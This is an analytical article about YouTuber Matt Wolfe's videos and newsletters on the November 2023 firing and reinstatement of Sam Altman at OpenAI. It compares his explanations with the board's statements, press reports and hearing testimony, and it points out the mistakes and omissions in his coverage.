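# Matt Wolfe's coverage of the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

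## Matt Wolfe, his audience and the five days at OpenAI

Matt Wolfe is an American YouTuber and newsletter writer who reviews artificial intelligence (AI) tools and explains AI news to people outside the industry. On 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later Altman returned to the job under a different board. Wolfe covered the events as they happened in videos and his newsletter, Future Tools, and returned to them in 2026 with *OpenAI CHAOS Exposed In Leaked Texts At Trial*, a video about messages executives exchanged during the crisis. His followers mostly came to him for product news and demonstrations, but during the crisis he had to explain who controls an AI company and whether a dispute over the technology's dangers had led to Altman's dismissal.

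### The channel and the newsletter

Wolfe has had a YouTube channel since April 2009. He began with digital marketing and plugins for WordPress, the website-building software, and took up AI in mid-2020, according to Defiance Media's *Exploring the AI World with Matt Wolfe* (2023). According to his website, Future Tools, new AI tools were appearing faster than anyone could track in late 2022, and Wolfe kept a private spreadsheet of the ones he had tried. He turned it into the site's public directory, and a newsletter developed alongside it.

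HubSpot, a marketing-software company whose creator network includes Wolfe's newsletter, describes him as an "entrepreneur, podcaster, blogger, affiliate marketer". An affiliate marketer earns commission on what readers buy through his links. HubSpot's description fits Wolfe's coverage of the crisis better than Defiance Media's, which introduced him as a "prominent journalist", because he did almost no reporting of his own that week. He worked from OpenAI's statements, press stories and posts on X, and described his running commentary on X as "armchair detective rumorings".

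Two sources show what Wolfe's audience wanted. The channel's description, reproduced in vidIQ's *Matt Wolfe YouTube Channel Stats* (2025), offers AI news every Saturday and "other cool nerdy tech" in between. Kinsey, in *Two years of building the future*, pictures the typical viewer typing "how do I explain AI to my dad" into the search bar. Kinsey co-founded Smooth Media, which works with Wolfe on the newsletter and its sponsorship, so the post's praise of his trustworthiness carries less weight.

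A better guide is the ordinary news video he made on the day of the firing, before he heard about it. The video is transcribed in *【マット・ウルフのAIニュース】英語解説を日本語で読む* (Wolfe, 2023), a Japanese series for people learning English. Wolfe complains that ChatGPT now cuts him off after 15 prompts and makes him wait two hours, so a 25-minute tutorial took about six hours to record. He tries out a Microsoft chatbot builder on his own website, looks at new Nvidia chips and admires a generated video of a hamster DJ. He mentions Altman twice, for pausing new ChatGPT subscriptions and for starting work on GPT-5, but does not discuss the board in the portion about OpenAI.

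No subscriber count dated November 2023 has turned up, so the size of the audience at that time has to be estimated. Passionfroot's undated *AI and the future of the creator economy with Matt Wolfe* gives the channel more than 360,000 subscribers. That figure is probably a little older than the crisis, and the true number somewhat higher, because Passionfroot calls the newsletter "Future Tools Weekly" and the newsletter was going out twice a week by early November 2023. vidIQ counted 771,000 subscribers on 27 June 2025. The latest figure, 977,000, is from OutlierKit's *Matt Wolfe YouTube channel analysis*, which appears to date from about July 2026, based on the channel age it lists. Future Tools now claims more than 250,000 newsletter readers, while HubSpot's undated listing gives 165,000.

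Wolfe was open about the sponsors and paid listings that support his work. *A new era of chips*, the Future Tools newsletter issue he sent on the day of the firing, carried an ad for Taplio, a tool for writing LinkedIn posts. The 22 November issue carried one for OpenCV University, which sells computer vision courses. He ends both issues by inviting companies to buy a newsletter sponsorship, a "YouTube integration" or a featured listing in the directory, and adds that he is "pretty picky". Advertising on YouTube may bring in rather little. vidIQ roughly estimated it at between $565 and $1,700 a month in mid-2025.

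None of this shows that money shaped what he said about Altman, and neither sponsor was a party to the dispute. A more plausible influence is his general commercial interest in new releases. His business was built on recommending new AI products, so it does better when companies keep releasing them, and his viewers cared most about OpenAI's releases.

### Who controlled OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. It later created a commercial arm to raise money, with a cap on investors' profits, but the non-profit stayed in control. When OpenAI (2023) announced the firing, it described the board of OpenAI, Inc., a registered charity, as "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". That board has the power to dismiss the chief executive.

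Unlike the directors of an ordinary company, OpenAI's directors did not answer to shareholders who could vote them out. Confino (2023), writing in *Fortune* during the crisis, quoted the company's charter: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, in this case humanity's rather than investors'. The directors had no duty to maximise profit and could in principle destroy most of the company's commercial value if they thought the mission required it.

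OpenAI's stated mission is to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman* explained that Microsoft's licence covered only "pre-AGI" technology and that the board determined when OpenAI had reached AGI. The directors could therefore, by their own judgment, put OpenAI's most valuable future system outside its main investor's reach. Wolfe's Future Tools issue from the day of the firing has one line about this, far down in a list of minor links. It mentions a committee at OpenAI that determines when AGI is here, "and it excludes Microsoft".

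Microsoft had put billions of dollars into OpenAI but had no seat on the board. It got a non-voting observer seat on 29 November, after the crisis, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Board Gives Microsoft ‘Non-Voting Observer’ Status*.

Six people sat on the board before the firing. Three were co-founders who worked at OpenAI. Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was president and chairman of the board, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three came from outside the company. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. Three other directors had left earlier in 2023 and had not been replaced, which reduced the number of votes needed to remove a director. OpenAI's bylaws let a simple majority do so in writing, without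 a meeting or warning, and on a board of six that took four votes. According to the Associated Press report in Newsday, four directors were behind the decision. They were the three outsiders and Sutskever, who publicly expressed regret within days.

People arguing about why the directors had fired Sam Altman soon used terms that most of Wolfe's viewers probably had not needed before. AI safety is work and policy aimed at preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to find out how to do the most good. Some of them prioritize catastrophic risk from AI, and commentators linked some of the directors to the movement. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible and regard most calls for caution as harmful.

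These labels are rough, and a person can favour quick product releases and still worry about AI safety. Altman, for example, had talked to Congress about the dangers of the technology. Wolfe nonetheless presented the groups as opposed in his Thanksgiving newsletter, the Future Tools issue of 22 November. In an item on Meta, which had just broken up its Responsible AI team, he wrote of "growing tensions between AI accelerationists and strong AI-safety proponents".

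### 17 to 22 November 2023

The events ran as follows.

- Friday 17 November: The board dismissed Altman at about noon in California. Its statement gave one reason, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and offered no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also took the chairmanship from Brockman, who was supposed to stay on as an employee. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers went too.
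- Saturday 18 and Sunday 19 November: Investors pressed for Altman's reinstatement, and he came to the office on Sunday to negotiate. Murati wanted him back as well, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch.
- Monday 20 November: Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. OpenAI's employees published a letter demanding that the board resign and threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. Sutskever signed it.
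- Tuesday 21 November: Late in the evening OpenAI announced what Kerr (2023), in *OpenAI reinstates Sam Altman as its chief executive*, reported as an "agreement in principle". Altman would return as chief executive. Bret Taylor, formerly of the software company Salesforce, would chair a new board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Altman and Brockman did not get theirs back, and Altman accepted an investigation into what had happened.
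- Wednesday 22 November: With the deal a few hours old, Wolfe sent out the Thanksgiving newsletter.

Anyone following the crisis live could easily get things wrong. On Monday morning, Meyer (2023) told *Fortune*'s readers in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* that Altman and Brockman "now work for Microsoft". By Wednesday, Wolfe could write that the move "wasn't a done deal".

Wolfe also made mistakes. His recap lists the staff letter before Shear's appointment, which had come the night before the letter. A few days later, in the transcript of his 25 November weekly round-up, Wolfe (2023) names Murati and Sutskever as the two interim chiefs who would not stay in the post, but the second was Shear, and Sutskever never held the post. Transcription software garbles names but seldom replaces one person's name with another's, so the mistake is probably Wolfe's. It misled viewers by presenting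 a director who had voted for the firing as an executive who stepped in afterwards.

Wolfe told his readers that "more than 97%" of employees had signed the letter. Counts differ because signatures kept arriving all day. HubSpot reported in a blog post on the crisis that more than 500 of 700 employees had signed by Monday morning and 738 by the end of the day, though 738 is more than the total staff it gave. The usual final count is 745 out of 770, or 96.8 per cent, so Wolfe's figure was slightly too high, but he was right that almost everyone signed. The count shows how isolated the board had become, but not whether its complaint about Altman's candour was true. The board had published nothing that would let employees, or Wolfe, judge that.

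### What remains of the coverage

Four pieces of Wolfe's work from those days are still available. Two are from 17 November. One is a few paragraphs at the top of that day's newsletter, above the story about chips that gave the issue its title, and the other is an unplanned video he recorded about 20 minutes after hearing the news. The Thanksgiving newsletter of 22 November contains his fullest written explanation of the crisis. The weekly round-up, from about 25 November, has a short summary of the crisis and then a longer passage on Q*, an OpenAI research project that the press had just begun to report on.

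The Future Tools newsletter had little more on the crisis after that. Its archive has no issue between 22 and 29 November, and the next titles are "Battle of the AI assistants" and "AI video is taking off".

In the round-up, Wolfe declines to go over the story in depth because he has "literally made four videos about it already" on YouTube. Searches by title and transcript, in English and Japanese, found only the first. The other three matter because they date from between 17 and 25 November, when the facts were changing daily and Wolfe's explanation changed with them. The only source found for his views in the middle of the crisis is the Thanksgiving newsletter, a considered summary from the morning after the deal. It cannot show what he was telling viewers over the weekend, when Altman's return was still in doubt.

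The two video transcripts also need care. Both come from the Japanese language-learning pages, where Altman appears as "Sam Alman" and Murati as "Mira Moradi". Figures can be wrong too. In the round-up, Wolfe describes a new model that can take in 200,000 tokens (the word fragments in which such systems measure text), but a few lines later the transcript gives "about 990,000" as the point where the model's memory begins to fail. He almost certainly said 90,000. The general sense of what he told his viewers is still clear, but the two newsletters are the safer source for his exact words.

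## 17 November 2023: Wolfe's first reading of the firing

On the day of the firing, Wolfe guessed in both an unplanned video and his newsletter that the board had dismissed Altman for talking too openly about the dangers of AI. Most of the evidence was against this, and some of it was in the announcement he read to his viewers.

The Japanese page that carries the video's transcript does not name the speaker, but the wording suggests he is very likely Wolfe. The speaker calls Altman "an excellent and balanced ambassador for the tech". That day's issue of Future Tools, signed "Matt", calls Altman "an excellent ambassador for tech" with "a very balanced approach". Both give the same unusual explanation for the firing. The speaker also says he had not planned to make a second video that day, which is consistent with Wolfe having already recorded a news video.

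### Twenty minutes after the news

Wolfe begins by reading from OpenAI's announcement, covering Altman's dismissal, Murati's appointment, the complaint about Altman's candour, part of the board's statement on its mission, and Brockman's loss of the chairmanship. He then turns to X, where the AI commentators he follows are posting only about the firing. His own post about it is 18 minutes old when he starts recording and has 8,000 views and 49 comments.

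He reads some of the replies. One commenter hopes the board "isn't choosing profits over safety", and Wolfe calls this a great point. Another suspects OpenAI could not keep up with demand. A third thinks someone must have hidden something very bad from the company. This last guess comes closest to the board's stated complaint, but Wolfe moves on without discussing it.

Much of the rest is praise for Altman. Wolfe says Altman always struck him as level-headed and sympathetic to people who fear AI, and that he talked about the dangers as well as the benefits at Congressional hearings. Wolfe asks, "Is that the problem?" and suggests that OpenAI may want "somebody that's only ever going to talk about the positives". The commenter's worry about profits may have prompted this idea, since that worry also assumes that the board cared less about safety than Altman did.

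Wolfe is confident that Altman will find another job if he wants one. His best guess, which nearly came true, is Microsoft, where he can picture Altman working directly with the chief executive, Satya Nadella. He also mentions Google, Inflection AI and Anthropic, and says it would be hilarious if Altman ended up at xAI, the company of Elon Musk, who was publicly feuding with Altman. Wolfe does not consider that Altman might get his old job back.

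Anthropic was an odd suggestion, and Wolfe repeated it in the newsletter. The company's founders had left OpenAI because they were troubled by its approach and wanted to build a rival that put more weight on safety. *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), a running collection of press reports and comment, quotes the journalist Eric Newcomer, who wrote that Altman was "certainly at the center of that decision". Wolfe does not seem to have thought of Altman as someone safety-minded colleagues had already left.

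Wolfe warns viewers that he has known the news for only 20 minutes, calls the video "off the cuff" and a "ramble rant", and promises updates as details emerge. He phrases his explanation for the firing as a question followed by a "maybe". This is a fair way to talk about breaking news, and viewers who listened to the end had good reason to treat his explanation as a first guess.

Wolfe gives readers less warning in the newsletter. He says he has "had the chance to initially process this news" and invites readers to reply with their own thoughts, but he does not say how recently he heard it. He still offers his explanation only as a "maybe", now in two sentences: Altman's caution may have been "part of the problem", and OpenAI may have wanted a leader who "never talks about the potential negatives".

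### Too open about the dangers?

Wolfe's theory that Altman had told the public too much does not fit the board's complaint about candour, which implied that Altman had told the directors too little or told them things that were untrue. Boards sometimes give a polite reason in place of the real one, so the mismatch does not rule the theory out. But Wolfe had no evidence that these directors disliked talk of danger.

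The announcement contained evidence against this reading. It opened by naming the non-profit's board as OpenAI's governing body and closed with a paragraph on the non-profit's control. Wolfe didn't read out either passage, the list of directors, or the line stating that the independent directors held no equity in OpenAI. The newsletter quotes the complaint about candour and names Murati, but its account of the firing also leaves out the non-profit.

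Without those facts, a viewer would naturally picture an ordinary company board that answers to investors and might well prefer a chief executive who doesn't frighten customers or invite regulation. But OpenAI's independent directors had no shares that would rise in value if Altman sounded more optimistic. Wolfe read aloud the board's sentence about its mission but didn't connect it to his theory.

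He also read out the board's reason for choosing Murati, that she led the company's "research, product, and safety functions", but left out the part praising her experience in AI governance and policy. Directors who wanted someone to talk only about the benefits of AI would be unlikely to have recommended her in those terms.

Wolfe said that firing such a successful leader did not make much sense to him. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Board Forces Out Sam Altman, for Cause* (2023), published the same day, explained how it could happen. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through his shares, so the company cannot fire him, but Altman owned none of OpenAI and a board vote was enough to remove him. According to Fortune (2023), Altman himself frequently noted that the board could fire him, and he had told Bloomberg that "no one person should be trusted here".

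Few people knew much about the directors that evening. The writer John Loeber, quoted in *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI*, recalled people on X asking "who on earth are Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner?" The announcement named Toner's research centre, and a policy researcher is unlikely to object to public discussion of AI's risks. A day later, Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023), in *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal*, added that Toner was the centre's director of strategy and that McCauley held an adjunct post at RAND, a policy research organisation. These jobs don't prove what either woman thought of Altman, but they make Wolfe's account of the two directors unlikely.

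The timing also fits Wolfe's theory poorly. Altman's best-known warnings came at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, six months before the firing. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, records him telling senators that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". If the directors objected to such remarks, it is hard to see why they waited until November. Viewers of the hearing could also have learned that a non-profit governed OpenAI, because Altman said so in his opening statement and Senator Cory Booker later asked him to explain why.

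By Friday night, reporters had found signs that Altman was on the less cautious side of a dispute at OpenAI. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the firing followed arguments among employees about whether the company was developing AI safely enough. Kara Swisher posted that OpenAI's "profit direction" and speed under Altman were at odds with a non-profit side that wanted more caution, according to Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?* Wolfe had probably finished recording before either report appeared, but they soon made his first explanation out of date.

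Many people with far more experience of Silicon Valley than Wolfe also took Altman's side before they knew the board's reasons. Lichtenberg and Ivanova quote the investor Ron Conway, who called the firing "shocking" and "irresponsible" and compared it to Apple's removal of Steve Jobs in 1985. Their own article leaned the other way and put Altman in "the accelerationist camp". That label is too simple. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reported that Altman had signed a public statement that year urging world leaders to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Wolfe was right that Altman talked about danger, but wrong to assume that the directors must therefore care about it less.

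### The guess about open source

Wolfe offered a second explanation in the video. He said that Altman seemed to support open-source AI, meaning models published for anyone to run and modify, and that this probably went against the board's philosophy. Wolfe left this explanation out of the newsletter.

The first half of this has some basis. At the Senate hearing, Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that a new law should not hold back "smaller companies, open source models, researchers". He later warned Senator Peter Welch that a new regulator might burden open-source projects with rules that only a company like OpenAI could afford to follow.

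But according to Hendrix, Altman also wanted the government to license the most capable systems and to be able to revoke those licences. When Ossoff pressed him on which models should need a licence, he suggested those that can manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He also warned that a smaller model could still do great harm. So he was asking for lighter rules for weaker models, but not for powerful ones to be freely available.

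OpenAI under Altman was also not very open about its best model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, complained to the senators that outsiders did not know what data OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, though he guessed that Altman did.

Wolfe gave no evidence for the second half of his guess, that the board was hostile to open source, and the announcement does not mention open source. The idea isn't absurd, since people who worry about the misuse of AI often object to open release because nobody can take a model back once others have copied it. Marcus, for instance, told TechCrunch that it was "a little bit careless" of Meta to let its LLaMA model out, though he thought the right answer would include a fair amount of open source.

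But if that was the board's objection, the directors were more cautious than Altman, and Wolfe's main theory was wrong. The two guesses are compatible only if the directors opposed open source for commercial reasons, to keep rivals from copying OpenAI's work. Wolfe did not say which motive he had in mind, and after 20 minutes he may not have noticed the conflict.

### Altman's manner and the word of Gary Marcus

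Wolfe based his case for Altman on how Altman came across in public and on what people who had met him said. The people Wolfe knew who had dealt with Altman had "nothing but good things to say". Wolfe included Marcus among them, "a mostly AI doomer type person" who had stood next to Altman at a hearing and felt that Altman "deeply cared about what he was doing".

Marcus did say something close to this. Near the end of the May hearing, he told the senators for the record that Altman's "sincerity in talking about those fears is very apparent physically" to someone sitting beside him. Wolfe's wording is closer to that of the chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just told Altman "you care deeply and intensely". Wolfe probably combined the two remarks. The difference is small, but Marcus was vouching only for the sincerity of Altman's fears about AI, not for how he ran the company.

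Marcus was much harsher on the company. In the same testimony he quoted OpenAI's founding promise to work free of any need for financial return, and said that seven years later it was "largely beholden to Microsoft". He complained that Altman had not told the senators what his worst fear was, which prompted the answer about significant harm. He said that Altman's values had "come clear" that day, but added that other people could buy such companies and do what they liked with them. His kind words also came at a hearing that had felt like the highlight of his life, as Marcus (2025) recalled in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*.

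"Doomer" is slang for someone who expects AI to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Marcus did not expect that. In an interview that the Taipei Times (2023) carried in June, he said, "I'm not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now". He had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, but according to CGTN he did not sign the later statement on extinction. Altman did, so by that measure Marcus was less worried about extinction than Altman.

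Marcus stressed the dangers of misinformation, manipulation and bad medical advice from systems that make things up. He told the senators that AGI might be 50 years away. The day before the firing, in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, Marcus (2023) celebrated a talk in which Altman seemed to have come to share his doubts about language models. He later took the sceptical side in *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*, a debate with Shapira over whether the chance of doom was about 50% or below 1%.

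Wolfe's label fits Marcus in a looser sense. Marcus wanted strict regulation, and in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* he argues that society should prepare now for more dangerous AI because he would not "bet the entire species" on his own forecast of slower progress. But viewers who took "doomer" literally would have thought that even a man who expected catastrophe trusted Altman, which made the endorsement sound stronger than it was.

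Even an accurate account of Marcus's opinion would have had little bearing on the board's complaint. A person can sincerely fear AI and still mislead his directors, and a good impression at a hearing doesn't show how he behaves in private. Geoffrey Irving had worked for Altman at OpenAI for two years. In a post a few days after the firing, reproduced in *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI*, he wrote that Altman "was always nice to me" but had lied to him on various occasions and treated others worse. One former employee's account doesn't prove the board right, but it suggests why pleasant encounters with Altman were weak evidence of his honesty.

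Marcus soon took the board's side. Fortune reported that by Sunday 19 November, with Altman's return looking likely, he was alarmed that investors might so easily overpower the directors. Soon after the crisis, he argued in *Not consistently candid* that the board had probably meant exactly what it said. Part of his evidence came from the hearing that had impressed Wolfe, where Altman told Senator John Kennedy under oath that he had no equity in OpenAI. Marcus called this "only half the truth", because Altman owned part of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, and Y Combinator owned part of OpenAI. OpenAI described the indirect stake as a "small investment", but Marcus thought it might be worth tens of millions of dollars and that Altman should have told the senators about it.

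## 18 to 22 November 2023: commerce against safety, Sutskever and effective altruism

By the Wednesday after the firing, Wolfe had a new explanation for it. He wrote in his Thanksgiving newsletter, under the headline "My Take on the OpenAI Fiasco", that OpenAI's commercial side had clashed with a non-profit board that wanted to develop AI safely. This fits the public evidence much better than his first-day guess that Altman had talked too much about danger, but OpenAI's interim chief executive had publicly denied part of the new explanation two days earlier. Wolfe also left out Ilya Sutskever, whose vote the three outside directors needed to fire Altman.

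### Two opposing forces

Wolfe is convinced that Altman and the directors all did "what they thought was best for the company" but disagreed about what that was. He says the commercial arm under Altman pursues AGI by raising money and "bringing AI products to the masses", while the non-profit arm, "aka the board", wants to concentrate on research into safe and responsible AI and thinks commercialisation gets in the way.

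There was a real tension between commerce and safety at OpenAI. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, the founders chose a non-profit because they did not want a single profit-seeking company to control superintelligence. They then found that even $1 billion would not go far in training large models, and the commercial arm was soon racing its rivals. Platformer cites a report in The Atlantic that OpenAI launched ChatGPT largely because it feared Anthropic was about to release a chatbot. Earlier in November 2023, OpenAI announced GPTs, custom chatbots that users could build themselves. Platformer called them a first step toward agents, software that carries out tasks on its own, and reported that their release infuriated Sutskever.

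Wolfe knew GPTs well. In the issue of Future Tools he sent on the day of the firing, he promoted his tutorial on building them and mentioned one he had made that "turns your face into a cat". In the Thanksgiving newsletter, he wrote that the two sides disagreed about commercialisation, but he did not mention GPTs or any other product the board might have objected to.

Wolfe's remark about the good of the company also misstates the directors' duty, which was to humanity. Staff alleged in their open letter that the board had told executives OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with its mission, according to CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023). Wolfe also equated the non-profit with the board, which hid that half the directors, including Altman, worked at the company.

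Wolfe's criticism of the board's silence was better supported. It "blows my mind", he wrote, that the directors still had not given a substantial explanation, which would have helped them "control the narrative". Platformer, which was much more sympathetic to the board's worries, agreed that the board's silence had let Altman become the hero of the story.

Wolfe paired the story with Meta's decision to break up its Responsible AI team and move most of its members to product and infrastructure work. He saw both companies as having "growing pains", and described OpenAI's as a battle between "its nonprofit values and its for-profit focus on accelerated innovation". The comparison partly works because both companies had to decide how cautious to be while competitors were moving quickly. But the same sort of tension had such different results because Meta's managers could reassign a safety team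 without a non-profit's permission, whereas OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive.

He left readers to consider how badly the drama had hurt OpenAI's reputation and, more importantly, whether the non-profit had lost its power. The new directors formally held the same powers as the old ones, but in practice the non-profit's position looked much weaker. CJR concluded a week later that the people who wanted faster AI research "appear to have won the day", though it did not call Altman's return an all-out victory.

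### The change of mind

Wolfe now described the board as the cautious side, the reverse of his guess on 17 November, but he did not tell readers of the Thanksgiving newsletter that he had changed his mind. He linked to the earlier issue of Future Tools as a "quick TL;DR on the initial news", where readers would have found the opposite explanation, uncorrected.

Wolfe doesn't mention the change in the weekly round-up either. He may have discussed it in one of the three missing videos, the natural place for it. He was right to drop his first guess, but saying that he had dropped it would have helped the readers who had believed it.

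### Shear's denial

At about 1 a.m. on Monday in California, hours after the board appointed him, Shear (2023) added a postscript to a statement on X. He said he had checked the board's reasons before taking the job. "The board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety," he wrote, and its reasoning was "completely different from that". He also said he would not have taken the job "without board support for commercializing our awesome models".

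This statement contradicts Wolfe's account on both safety and commerce. Wolfe reported Shear's appointment and role in the negotiations but left out the statement, which was two days old and widely quoted.

Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had already said much the same. Platformer quotes him telling staff on Saturday that the decision had nothing to do with the company's "financial, business, safety or security/privacy practices" and blaming "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". The New York Times also saw the message, according to its report, which Deccan Herald republished as *The fear and tension that led to Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI*.

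There are reasons not to treat these denials as final. Lightcap was not a director. Shear had just taken over a company whose staff were threatening to leave, and he needed to reassure them and Microsoft that OpenAI would keep selling its products. According to Read's *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama*, by Tuesday Shear was reportedly telling people that he would not stay unless the board explained the firing in writing. Wolfe also reported a version of this threat. If Shear still wanted the reasons in writing on Tuesday, his assurance on Monday deserves less weight. The word "specific" also leaves room for a more general worry about how Altman was running the company.

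The choice of Shear is some evidence for Wolfe's account. In *Altman@Microsoft, Shear@OpenAI, Chaos@Everywhere*, a video made that Monday, the YouTube channel AI Explained quotes him saying in September that he favoured a slowdown in AI development, and plays an interview in which he puts the probability of doom at "between five and 50" per cent. Directors who cared mainly about growth would probably not have picked him. Fortune (2023) reported that when Altman returned, after Shear had been in charge for roughly 72 hours, Shear welcomed the deal as the path that "maximized safety".

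Shear's statement is therefore strong evidence against the safety explanation that Altman wanted to release a particular system the board thought too dangerous. It is much weaker evidence against the broader safety explanation that the directors had stopped trusting Altman to run a company with OpenAI's mission. Wolfe's description of two forces is vague enough to fit both explanations.

### The disputes over Toner and D'Angelo

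Before giving his own view, Wolfe relays two online claims about personal disputes. He writes that "some believe" tension between Altman and Helen Toner led to the firing, and that "others report" Altman wanted Adam D'Angelo off the board.

By then the Toner dispute was more than a rumour. Willison (2023), in *22nd November 2023*, linked to a New York Times report on the board's feuds and called it the first he had seen to offer "a glimmer of an explanation". In the report's central episode, as summarised by Futurism, Altman reprimanded Toner for a policy paper she had co-written that October, saying it put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. The newspaper based this account partly on an email it had seen. *Decoding Intentions* criticised the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" on safety it may have set off, according to The Decoder's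 *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. It praised Anthropic for at first holding back its chatbot, Claude. Read found the policy paper's passages on OpenAI "wildly complimentary", which made Altman's anger harder to understand.

Senior leaders, including Sutskever, then discussed whether to remove Toner. The Decoder cites a New Yorker account in which Altman set directors against one another to get her out. Each seat mattered a great deal on such a small board, and Willison notes that the directors had also been arguing for more than a year about who should fill the empty ones.

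This dispute fits the board's public complaint better than Wolfe's theory does. Although its subject was safety, the quarrel was about who would control the board and whether directors could believe what Altman told them about each other. If he did play them off against one another, they could have lost confidence in him without disagreeing about any product. Wolfe included this possibility in a list of rumours but did not develop it.

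The case against D'Angelo was weaker. His company, Quora, had built a chatbot product called Poe that relied on both ChatGPT and Claude, and Read says that people looking for a rational motive blamed the whole crisis on him. But Altman negotiated his return with D'Angelo, who was the only director to keep his seat. Keeping him could have been a compromise, but it would be an odd outcome if he had engineered the firing to protect his business.

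### Sutskever

AI Explained's first video on the crisis, *Altman Out*, goes through a detailed account Greg Brockman had posted of Sutskever's part in the firing. On Thursday night Sutskever texted Altman to arrange a call at noon on Friday, and on that call he told Altman the board was firing him. At 12.19 he texted Brockman, who learned a few minutes later that he had lost his board seat.

Employees then asked Sutskever whether this was a coup. He said he could see why they chose the word but disagreed, because the board was "doing its duty to the mission of the non-profit". When they asked whether such backroom removals were a good way to govern the company, he admitted the process was not ideal.

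On Sunday night Brockman's wife, Anna, pleaded with Sutskever at the office to change his mind. Sutskever had officiated at the couple's wedding, according to Read. On Monday morning he posted, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions", and signed the staff letter. He wrote in the post that he never meant to harm OpenAI, but he did not withdraw the complaint about Altman's candour. He may have regretted the consequences without deciding the board had been wrong about Altman.

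Sutskever's motives were already in dispute. AI Explained's second video cites reports that Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October, which suggests a personal grievance. It also quotes one OpenAI researcher who attributed the firing to "ego and power-hungriness" and describes another who thought Sutskever felt an almost sacred duty to prevent disaster.

None of this is in the Thanksgiving newsletter. In the round-up, Wolfe mentions Sutskever only in the mistaken line about two interim chiefs. He does not say in any of the four surviving pieces that Sutskever voted for the firing, regretted it or signed the letter.

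Leaving out Sutskever makes the conflict between commerce and safety look simpler than it was. He had helped build the technology OpenAI sold, yet he voted with the outside directors and then joined the staff against them. Without him, Wolfe's readers would have assumed that everyone inside the company wanted to go faster and only the board objected, when OpenAI's own leaders were divided.

### Effective altruism

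Many people online blamed effective altruism. Read quotes Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, complaining that "some EA, decel, AI safety coup" had destroyed $80 billion of value. "EA" is short for effective altruism, and a "decel" is someone who wants to slow AI down. Know Your Meme's *Firing of Sam Altman from OpenAI* links to an explainer that presents the crisis as a divide between effective altruists and "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism. The movement was an easy target because, as Platformer notes, its reputation had collapsed a year earlier along with that of Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent supporter who defrauded customers of his exchange, FTX, out of billions of dollars.

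Two of the directors did have ties to it. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* (2023), a hostile opinion piece, lists them:

- Tasha McCauley sat on the UK board of the Centre for Effective Altruism.
- Toner had spoken at the movement's conferences and worked at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of research on AI risk.
- Both women were on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

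The New York Times also described Toner as part of the effective altruist community, in a report that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser republished as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. But OpenAI told the news site VentureBeat that "None of our board members are effective altruists". That denial is hard to believe in McCauley's case, although a person can work with a movement and reject its label.

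Saying that effective altruism caused the firing is a much bigger claim. The Daily Beast claims that all the remaining directors had links to the movement but gives none for D'Angelo. It counts Sutskever because he thought AI could threaten humanity's existence, a view shared by many people outside the movement, including Altman. That leaves two directors with established ties, and the firing took four votes.

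Effective altruism may also have mattered because Altman's colleagues wanted to distance OpenAI from it. Gwern (2023), in *November 2023 Gwern.net newsletter with links on TODO*, summarises reporting that OpenAI executives told Sutskever the paper was a pretext for wanting a director out, and that the aim was to make the company more independent of effective altruism. In that account, their attempt to do so helped turn Sutskever against Altman.

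Wolfe does not name effective altruism in either newsletter or either transcript. The closest he comes is a line about accelerationists and safety proponents, which refers to Meta and Microsoft. It is unknown whether he discussed the movement in the three missing videos. Leaving it out of the newsletter spared his readers a weak conspiracy theory, but gave them no help if they came across Armstrong's complaint or a similar one.

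### Other explainers that week

Wolfe leaves out effective altruism, and neither of AI Explained's videos names it. Those videos do tell viewers more about their sources. The narrator credits The Information for reports of the staff meeting and the resignations, and later cites Bloomberg and The Atlantic. Wolfe names no news outlet in his item on OpenAI, although some of its phrases may have carried links.

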